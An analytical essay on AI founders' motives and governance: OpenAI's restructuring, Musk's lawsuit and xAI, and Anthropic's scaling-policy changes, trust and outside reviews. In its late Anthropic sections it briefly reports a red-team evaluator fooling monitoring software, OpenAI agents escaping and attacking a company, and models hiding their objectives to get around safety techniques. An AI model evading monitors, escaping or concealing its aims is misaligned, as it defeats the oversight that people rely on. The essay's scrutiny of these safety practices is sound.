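OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025. According to Murray and Andhov, it had spent almost a year negotiating the terms with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. It had first planned for the nonprofit to give up control, but dropped that plan during the talks. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept special rights over how the company is run. Microsoft holds 27%, and employees and other investors hold 47%. Murray and Andhov describe the result as a profit-seeking enterprise "with a charitable shareholder".

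Removing the caps on investors' returns gives the nonprofit more if OpenAI is moderately successful, but less if AGI makes it extremely valuable, which is the outcome OpenAI was founded to prepare for. Suppose the caps had added up to $1 trillion. If the company were worth $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the old arrangement and would get $260 billion under the new one. If AGI made the company worth $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $9 trillion before, compared with $2.6 trillion now. With these caps, the new arrangement is worse for the nonprofit whenever the company is worth more than about $1.35 trillion. The nonprofit can also receive extra shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years, which would narrow the gap.

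According to the 2019 draft, success would probably create "orders of magnitude more value" than OpenAI owed its investors and staff. If that is right, the founders gave away most of what they had promised to humanity. They may have had little choice, because investors who had seen ChatGPT were reluctant to accept a cap on their returns. Researchers found similar mission drift in microfinance, where lenders changed most when their ownership changed.

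OpenAI's statements of its mission changed as well. Drafts of its 2015 announcement described an organisation with no obligation to make money. In its tax filing for 2023, OpenAI still said that it would build AI that "safely benefits humanity", without needing a financial return. In the filing for 2024, it dropped both ideas and said only that it would ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. The missing "safely", which critics noticed, is weaker evidence of drift than it seems, because OpenAI had used almost the same short sentence in its charter since 2018 and covered safety separately. The removal of the words about money is more informative, because they described a real limit that no longer existed.

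OpenAI's changes look more like drift than a plan. The founders argued about structure in private for months, and people secretly planning to get rich through a charity would not have needed a profit cap or a board that could dismiss the chief executive. But some of the largest changes came from the company's leaders, and Altman led it through all of them, so drift may describe the organisation better than it describes him.

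### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk sued in 2024, and the case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. He said Altman and Brockman "stole a charity" to which he had given $38 million. His lawyers argued that the two had moved the nonprofit's staff and intellectual property into the for-profit company, leaving the nonprofit a shell, and had then enriched themselves and their investors. He wanted up to $150 billion returned to the nonprofit, Altman and Brockman removed, and the for-profit company dismantled.

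OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk had supported a for-profit, that he had donated without conditions, and that he was suing to hurt a competitor, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Each side spent much of the trial attacking the other's motives. Brockman had to testify about his stake in OpenAI, worth billions of dollars. This made the old note about reaching $1 billion more embarrassing, but nobody in 2017 could have known the stake would grow so large, so its current value is weak evidence of how strong the temptation was then.

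On 18 May the jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. It was an advisory jury, so the judge made the final decision, and she agreed. The claims had a three-year time limit, and the jury did not rule on their merits (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Musk's lawyers said he would appeal.

The verdict therefore doesn't show that OpenAI kept to its mission, or that Musk's complaint was false or made in bad faith. Murray and Andhov draw the more useful lesson that the public can't rely on private individuals to enforce a nonprofit's purpose. Musk was a rich and determined donor with his own copies of the emails, and he still failed to get a ruling on the central question. The attorneys general, who could threaten to block the restructuring, had more effect than he did.

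### Musk and xAI

Musk told a journalist in 2016 that no one company or person should control AI, and that he had helped to create OpenAI for this reason. By 2017 he wanted control of OpenAI, and in 2018 he wanted to merge it into Tesla, a carmaker with a duty to its shareholders. He has consistently feared a rival's AI for a decade, but has been much less consistent in applying his objection to one person having too much power over AI to himself.

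Musk registered xAI in Nevada on 9 March 2023. Within weeks he signed an open letter, dated 22 March, calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. He didn't announce xAI until July.

Musk's signature on the pause letter is weak evidence about his sincerity. Critics saw it as an obvious trick, since a pause would have held OpenAI back while xAI caught up. But a sincere founder who thought a pause would be best, and doubted that anyone would agree to one, would also have had reason to sign and prepare to build in case it failed. Suppose a sincere Musk had an 80% chance of signing, and a Musk who only wanted to slow OpenAI down had a 70% chance. Someone who began at even odds should then raise the probability that he was sincere to only about 53%. xAI also never broke the terms of the letter, since its first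 model, released that November, was weaker than GPT-4.

Musk's silence about his new company matters more. People who read his name on the letter would have assumed he was a worried outsider, when he had just registered a competitor. Like Altman's 2015 plan to hold back a letter on regulation until his own lab was under way, Musk's silence counts against his candour more than against his belief in the danger.

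When he announced xAI, Musk said that he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that a pause didn't seem realistic. This counterfactual argument was stronger for him than for the founders of DeepMind or OpenAI, because several large companies were already racing. In Gan's model, each new company adds less danger than the last. But the argument also requires xAI to be safer than the companies it might displace. Musk thought it would be, because an AI designed to seek the truth about the universe would find humans interesting and want to keep them alive. But being interesting may not protect humans, since scientists find mice interesting and still harm some of them in experiments.

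xAI's conduct gives little support to the claim that it is more careful than its rivals. In July 2025 its chatbot, Grok, praised Hitler in public posts. xAI released its next model, Grok 4, a day later, and published a safety report on it only the following month. A founder who built because others were reckless should have found this hard to accept.

The evidence suggests that Musk's fear is real, but that his reasoning about who can be trusted with the technology is motivated. Rivalry with Altman would explain much of the same behaviour. We can't distinguish these explanations from the record, because OpenAI is both the company Musk says he fears and the one that succeeded without him. A change in xAI's legal status counts against his account of his own motives. xAI began as a public benefit corporation, as OpenAI's for-profit arm is now, but CNBC reported in 2025 that it had given up that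 status by May 2024, less than three months after Musk first sued OpenAI for abandoning its public purpose.

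## Applying the checks to Anthropic

Anthropic's founders had a stronger case than DeepMind's or OpenAI's that others would build AGI anyway, because both of those companies were already trying to when Anthropic was founded in 2021. But they had just left OpenAI, which was itself founded to beat a rival, so they had good reason to expect that starting another company would intensify the race.

### The race to the top

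Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger of building AI depends on how carefully people train a system, how well they can see what it is doing inside, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He thinks the odds are not fixed and that the right choices can make the risks very small. If several companies will be able to build powerful AI anyway, a company that learns to do it safely can help protect everyone, provided the others copy it.

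Amodei calls this copying a "race to the top". Companies compete for researchers, customers and good publicity, so when one becomes known for a responsible practice, the others have a reason to adopt it. He says the phrase doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. When recruits choose Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates mention it.

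*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), written two months earlier, argued that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian governments. Amodei mentioned that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he himself survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He therefore has a non-financial motive for building AI, though it could bias his judgement just as easily as a financial one.

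Amodei writes that a leading company can do more to raise other companies' safety practices, but admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He adds in a footnote that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is therefore drawing its rivals into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. He thinks this is a bad trade if even the best current practices are far from good enough.

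### Putting the strategy through the net-risk test

In the net-risk test, the race to the top makes rivals' systems safer and the faster pace makes them more dangerous. Suppose again that the risk is 20% without Anthropic and 10% if its system decides the outcome, which has a 25% chance of happening. Suppose also that Anthropic adds 4 points to the risk from everyone else by speeding them up. The result then depends on how much of this its good example removes:

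| Points removed by Anthropic's example | Total risk with Anthropic | Change from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.5% | 0.5 points higher |
| 2 | 19% | 1 point lower |
| 4 | 17.5% | 2.5 points lower |
| 6 | 16% | 4 points lower |

There is fairly good evidence that rivals have copied Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a set of rules for handling catastrophic risks that it published in September 2023. In a post reviewing the policy, Anthropic (2026) says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, counts 11 other companies with such frameworks and says that the frameworks helped to shape laws in California, New York and the European Union. It is harder to tell how much safer this has made rivals' systems, because a company can copy a framework without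 spending much on the safeguards.

Amodei says leading makes the race to the top much more effective, but his best example comes from when Anthropic was behind. OpenAI had the strongest public model in September 2023, and it copied Anthropic's policy anyway. Anthropic could perhaps have kept much of its influence on safety while doing less to speed up the field.

Amodei says that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic's chance of deciding the outcome is substantial but well short of certain.

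Nobody has measured how much Anthropic speeds up its rivals, although Amodei has admitted that it does to some degree. The founders may also have made OpenAI more dangerous by leaving and taking some of its most safety-minded people with them. There is little evidence about how much safer Anthropic's most powerful systems would be than the ones they displaced, because no company has yet built the kind of system the founders fear.

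### Whether Anthropic promised to stay behind the frontier

Many people worried about AI believed Anthropic had promised not to release systems more capable than everyone else's. Its public statements were weaker. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic said it generally didn't publish research on making AI more capable, because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It also said it had held back the first version of Claude, its AI model, in 2022, and had begun releasing it once the gap between Claude and the best public systems was smaller. But it argued in the same document that safety researchers need to work on the most capable models, so it never ruled out building them.

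The evidence for a stronger promise comes from private conversations. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 and advertised it as better than its rivals. The early investor Dustin Moskovitz and the writer Gwern Branwen then each said Amodei had given them the impression that Anthropic's releases would not advance the frontier.

Anthropic gave other investors a different impression. TechCrunch reported in April 2023 that the company was seeking money for a model ten times as capable as the best then available. Anthropic told these investors that whoever trained the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up.

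This suggests that some worried people held a comforting belief that was hard to reconcile with Anthropic's pitch to investors. If the founders knew about that belief, this counts against their candour. I don't think the evidence shows that Anthropic broke a public promise, and Moskovitz and Branwen may have misunderstood or misremembered what Amodei said. Emails or notes from 2021 and 2022 could settle the question, as such records did for parts of OpenAI's history, but nobody has published them.

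Anthropic now openly defends being at the frontier. In October 2026 the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin published nine complaints about the company, which *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces along with Amodei's reply. One was that Anthropic had said "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei accepted that the company could have handled this better, but wrote that he had repeatedly learned that being at the frontier makes the race to the top hugely more effective.

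In 2023 Anthropic cited not wanting to speed up AI as a reason for restraint, and in 2026 Amodei cited wanting to influence others as a reason to lead. This looks a little like motivated reasoning, because the new reason supports what the company would have wanted to do anyway. Amodei could answer this suspicion by describing safety practices that rivals ignored while Anthropic was behind and adopted once it was ahead.

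### How the promise to pause disappeared

Anthropic's 2023 scaling policy required it to have certain safeguards in place before its models reached certain levels of capability. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* quotes Anthropic as saying that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models improve too quickly for the safeguards to be ready. The article also quotes a critic who says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast". The policy was less binding than the ropes that held Ulysses, because Anthropic could always amend it.

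It did so in stages. Anthropic (2026) lists its amendments on its website, and three of them loosened a rule at about the time the rule began to cause difficulty:

| Date | What Anthropic was facing | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | It had finished its latest tests three days late | It extended the interval between tests from three months to six |
| May 2025 | It was about to apply a stricter security standard for the first time | It excluded sophisticated insiders from the thieves this standard had to stop |
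| February 2026 | It found it increasingly hard to rule out that a model could do a junior researcher's job | It replaced this threshold with a higher one and dropped the implied promise to pause |

Anthropic had a reason for each change. For example, it said that the three-month deadline led to rushed tests, which could miss dangerous abilities. It also tightened the policy in other ways, such as adding a threshold for AI that can speed up AI research. But on 10 February 2026 Anthropic said that its newest model had not reached the threshold for doing a junior researcher's job, and that it was becoming harder to be confident about this. The policy that removed the threshold took effect only two weeks later.

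In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic argued that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admitted that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it was removing a promise before that promise had required it to pause.

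Anthropic also said it had expected its tests to give clearer answers. Its models could pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but those results didn't show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies were out of date by the time they finished. Governments had also done less than Anthropic had hoped, and it thought some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for a company to put in place alone.

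Williams and Freund were rather negative about the new policy at first, but became more positive after studying it closely. They think it is better for a company to be honest than to leave in place a promise it would probably break. The old rules also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level, since admitting it would have been very expensive. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and agreed to publish regular reports on the risks from its models, including those it uses only internally.

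Williams and Freund also found that the old promise was weaker than many people thought. The 2023 policy already let Anthropic loosen its rules in an extreme emergency, and the second version let it do so if a rival was about to reach the same capabilities without similar safeguards. They say Anthropic failed to correct the many people who believed the promise was binding.

Anthropic's old policy began with strong safeguards, which it could lower if its rivals didn't match them. The new policy begins with weaker safeguards, and Anthropic will strengthen them if its rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. This removes much of the pressure on rivals to improve, and Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

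Calvin complained that Anthropic had abandoned its commitment to slow down or stop when it couldn't show that its models were safe. Amodei replied that the company needed the flexibility. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* adds that Anthropic was worth more each time it weakened the policy. This is weak evidence that money was the reason, because its value rose so quickly that almost any series of decisions would have fitted the pattern. I find it more telling that Anthropic loosened several rules just as they began to constrain it.

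The earlier amendments look like institutional drift. Drift explains version 3.0 less well, because the policy requires Anthropic's chief executive to propose any change and its board to approve it. Amodei and the board must have dropped the promise deliberately.

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. In one, it has a model that could double the pace of AI progress and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the other, every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that it is safe, and Anthropic has yet to match them. Neither is likely when several companies are a few months apart and disagree about safety. Anthropic also decides for itself whether either has occurred. The promise is therefore nearly as easy to avoid as OpenAI's promise to help a rival that gets close to AGI first.

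Anthropic revised the policy three more times by the end of May 2026, and none of the changes it listed restored the promise. In version 3.1, it clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Any company has that freedom, so outsiders cannot infer from the clarification what Anthropic will do.

### Who can overrule the founders

Anthropic's main protection against commercial pressure is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the lawyers who designed the trust, explained that it would gain this power over time. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that shareholders could apparently overrule or abolish it. Legal scholars were still making a similar objection when Anthropic filed for its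 share sale in June 2026. They found that a large enough majority of investors could end the arrangement (Fortune, 2026).

The trust was better protected by the time of the sale. According to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), the trust can appoint four of the seven directors, and the founders effectively control the other three seats. Dissolving the trust requires the consent of all seven founders and a majority of shareholders' votes, so outside investors can't dissolve it by themselves and any one founder can block its dissolution.

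But the founders could still get rid of the arrangement if they agreed with each other. Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, told NPR that founders and employees could join forces against the trustees in a dispute over whether to delay a model. Mowshowitz read the prospectus and also concluded that founders and employees can overrule the trust together. As Elster found with many constitutions, the arrangement mostly binds other people. It restrains investors now, and will restrain the founders' successors, more than it restrains the founders.

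The scaling policy gives the trust some further influence. Normally the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy decide whether a model is safe enough. If their argument depends heavily on the claim that rivals' models would be dangerous anyway, the board and the trust must also approve. This rule is sensible because it adds scrutiny to the argument that founders find most convenient. Since April 2026 the trust can also ask for an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports, and it has to approve the reviewers. The trust's independence would be much easier to judge if we knew of a profitable release that it had delayed against Amodei's wishes.

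### Seven founders and 5,300 employees

Alongside the share sale, Anthropic raised another $26 billion from private investors. NPR reported that each founder's stake was worth more than $20 billion. Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that all seven founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. If they do, each would keep about $4 billion at that valuation, so the pledge reduces their financial motive without removing it. They would also still have the power and status of running the company.

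The staff have a financial motive too. Anthropic's 5,300 employees held shares worth an estimated $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each, though early employees presumably own far more than recent ones. Employees could sell up to 10% of their shares on the first day of trading. Many of the people who might object to a dangerous release therefore have most of their wealth in shares whose price could fall if they stopped the release.

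On the day of the sale, Amodei said that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and would not give in to business or political pressure. This was easy to say on a day of celebration, but he said it in front of the new shareholders, who will find it harder to claim they weren't warned if Anthropic delays a model.

Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, according to Nolan's *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026). Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told her that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. We would expect this from a company that has hired so many people so quickly. To know how much the culture has changed, we would need figures on why people joined and who left, which five anonymous accounts can't provide.

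On the day of the share sale, Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had resigned in September over the dangers of advanced AI, joined more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. They wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more powerful ones with little or no human help.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to get everyone killed. Adler is describing only people he knows, so we can't tell how common this opinion is. These researchers could also think this because Anthropic is ahead, not because it is careless.

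The split still matters because of the unilateralist's curse: when any one of several well-meaning actors can go ahead alone, the one who most overestimates the benefits is likely to do so. Coxon and others share the founders' fear and know the field well, but they have concluded that Anthropic is making things worse.

### What Anthropic has given up

Some of the better evidence that Amodei is sincere comes from his behaviour in private. 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report by The Information, describes a closed meeting at which a director proposed advertising AI's benefits, such as new drugs. Amodei refused immediately, saying that the technology raised questions about humanity's survival. While he was at OpenAI, his safety team's worry that GPT-3 might turn out to be AGI delayed a $1 billion investment from Microsoft by months. He had no safety-focused company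 to promote then, and the delay hurt his employer.

The same report says he has long feared that Altman would end up controlling the most powerful AI. This fear resembles Musk's worry about DeepMind, and it is the kind of enmity that leads teams to cut corners in the race model by Armstrong and colleagues.

Amodei says that Anthropic has given up revenue, and large parts of its commercial lead, for its mission. In his reply to Calvin he listed examples from the past year, including the company's support for a California safety law, its strict filters against biological weapons, its delay in releasing a model called Mythos and its refusal to sell to Chinese-owned companies. Mowshowitz agrees that these decisions were costly, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic into several of them. An estimate of the revenue lost in each case would help outsiders tell the large sacrifices from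 the small ones.

Anthropic made its clearest sacrifice in a dispute with the Pentagon, when it refused to let the US military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using the company's models, and the Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a risk to national security. Nolan reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals court upheld the label in September. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could damage its reputation and drive away customers even if it wins.

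An insincere company would have been much less likely to accept these costs. But the dispute was about surveillance and weapons, so it is better evidence of whether Anthropic will lose money for a principle than of whether it will delay a model that might cause a catastrophe. In the same month, Anthropic dropped its implied promise to delay such a model.

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside experts with roughly the same access as employees, without waiting for its rivals to do the same. This costs little money, but the evaluators may find something embarrassing. METR, an independent group that tests AI systems, describes an earlier trial in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026). One of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort, though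 the monitors would almost certainly have caught an AI whose private reasoning they could also read. Evaluators can report problems like this but can't halt the work, so the founders still fall short of what Walzer would have wanted from them.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), his two main reasons were to protect the model better against theft and to improve its alignment. No security incident had forced the decision, and Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in such a close race.

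Forecasters at the AI Futures Project expected the training delay to achieve very little. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that their model's median estimate of the delay in dangerous capabilities was two to three days, although they thought this was slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's researchers carry on with other work while the training run is on hold. The training delay might still cost the company more than this suggests, since customers will probably have to wait longer for a better product. Amodei announced it eleven days after the share sale, too late for the news to affect the price Anthropic received.

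A less noticeable promise could matter more. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making AI more capable. The forecasters estimated that continuing this wait while progress accelerated would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Amodei also wants a law that would make every company wait 60 to 90 days.

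These steps fit awkwardly with Anthropic's business plan. In his September essay Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement must be "pursued very carefully, if at all". The next month Anthropic filed its prospectus. Mowshowitz concluded from it that the core of the plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. He also expected that Anthropic would not slow down much unless the whole industry did. The training delay shows that it will do slightly more on its own than he expected, but Anthropic still told investors that it needs the self-improvement Amodei had warned the public about.

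Amodei's call for a slowdown is some evidence against motivated reasoning. In 2023 he thought a pause made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He changed his mind after AI began to speed up AI research and after OpenAI's agents escaped and attacked another company in July 2026. He named the evidence that had persuaded him, and the new conclusion is less convenient for his company, although a slowdown that applied to everyone would leave Anthropic near the front.

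### What METR's reviews found

In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right as of July. But *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) attributed this mainly to the models not yet being capable enough, rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, and these suggested that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

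METR's next review, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), makes this conclusion less reassuring. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. If the models are safe mainly because their abilities are limited, a margin of safety that would once have lasted a year might now last six months.

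METR also thought Anthropic's August risk report had understated this acceleration. On 10 November Anthropic told investors in an amended prospectus that it had reached its scaling policy's threshold for AI-driven progress. It said it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had seen from current ones. Under the original approach, reaching such a threshold could have forced Anthropic to pause until its safeguards were strong enough, but the current policy mainly requires it to explain itself, work on its safety goals and accept more outside review.

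These reviews are among the best evidence we have about Anthropic, because METR saw confidential material and criticised the company openly. Anthropic deserves credit for giving METR that access. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative about the acceleration, on the grounds that publishing it could help other developers go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the public has to trust METR's judgement about what was redacted. The reviews also don't compare Anthropic with its rivals, so they don't show whether its systems are safer than the ones they would displace.

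### What would make Anthropic stop

Amodei wrote in his November essay that he believed it was possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is the closest Anthropic now comes to an unconditional promise to stop, but it is hard to say what would trigger it. If one method of controlling AI fails, a founder can always hope that another will work. When OpenAI's agents escaped, Amodei called for a slower pace. That was sensible, but he could respond to each later incident in the same way.

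He also hasn't said how much danger would count as unsafe. If he expects some companies to choose badly, his estimate of a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity is consistent with his view that the right choices can make the risks very small. But he could say what "very small" means, as Compton reportedly did before the first atomic test.

The promise also seems to conflict with the scaling policy, in which Anthropic argued that a careful company could make the world less safe by pausing alone. The net-risk test shows how both could be true. If nobody can build AI safely, Anthropic's system would be about as dangerous as anyone else's, so building it first would have no safety benefit. Anthropic would then reduce the risk only if its good example protected people more than its speed endangered them. By the same reasoning, it should consider stopping if it finds that its own systems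 are no safer than its rivals', long before it concludes that safe AI is impossible.

Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". Anthropic might therefore not notice that a model was dangerous, and a rule to stop only on clear proof of danger could fail when it is needed.

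A better rule would treat the loss of reliable tests as enough reason to stop. For example, Anthropic could promise to halt training if its embedded evaluators reported, for two models in a row, that they could no longer tell whether the model was hiding its aims. It could also promise to halt if METR stopped agreeing that the risk was low and still disagreed after a fixed period of extra safety work. Anthropic could adopt either rule now and let the trust decide when the condition had been met, so that the decision wouldn't depend on what Amodei had come to believe by then.
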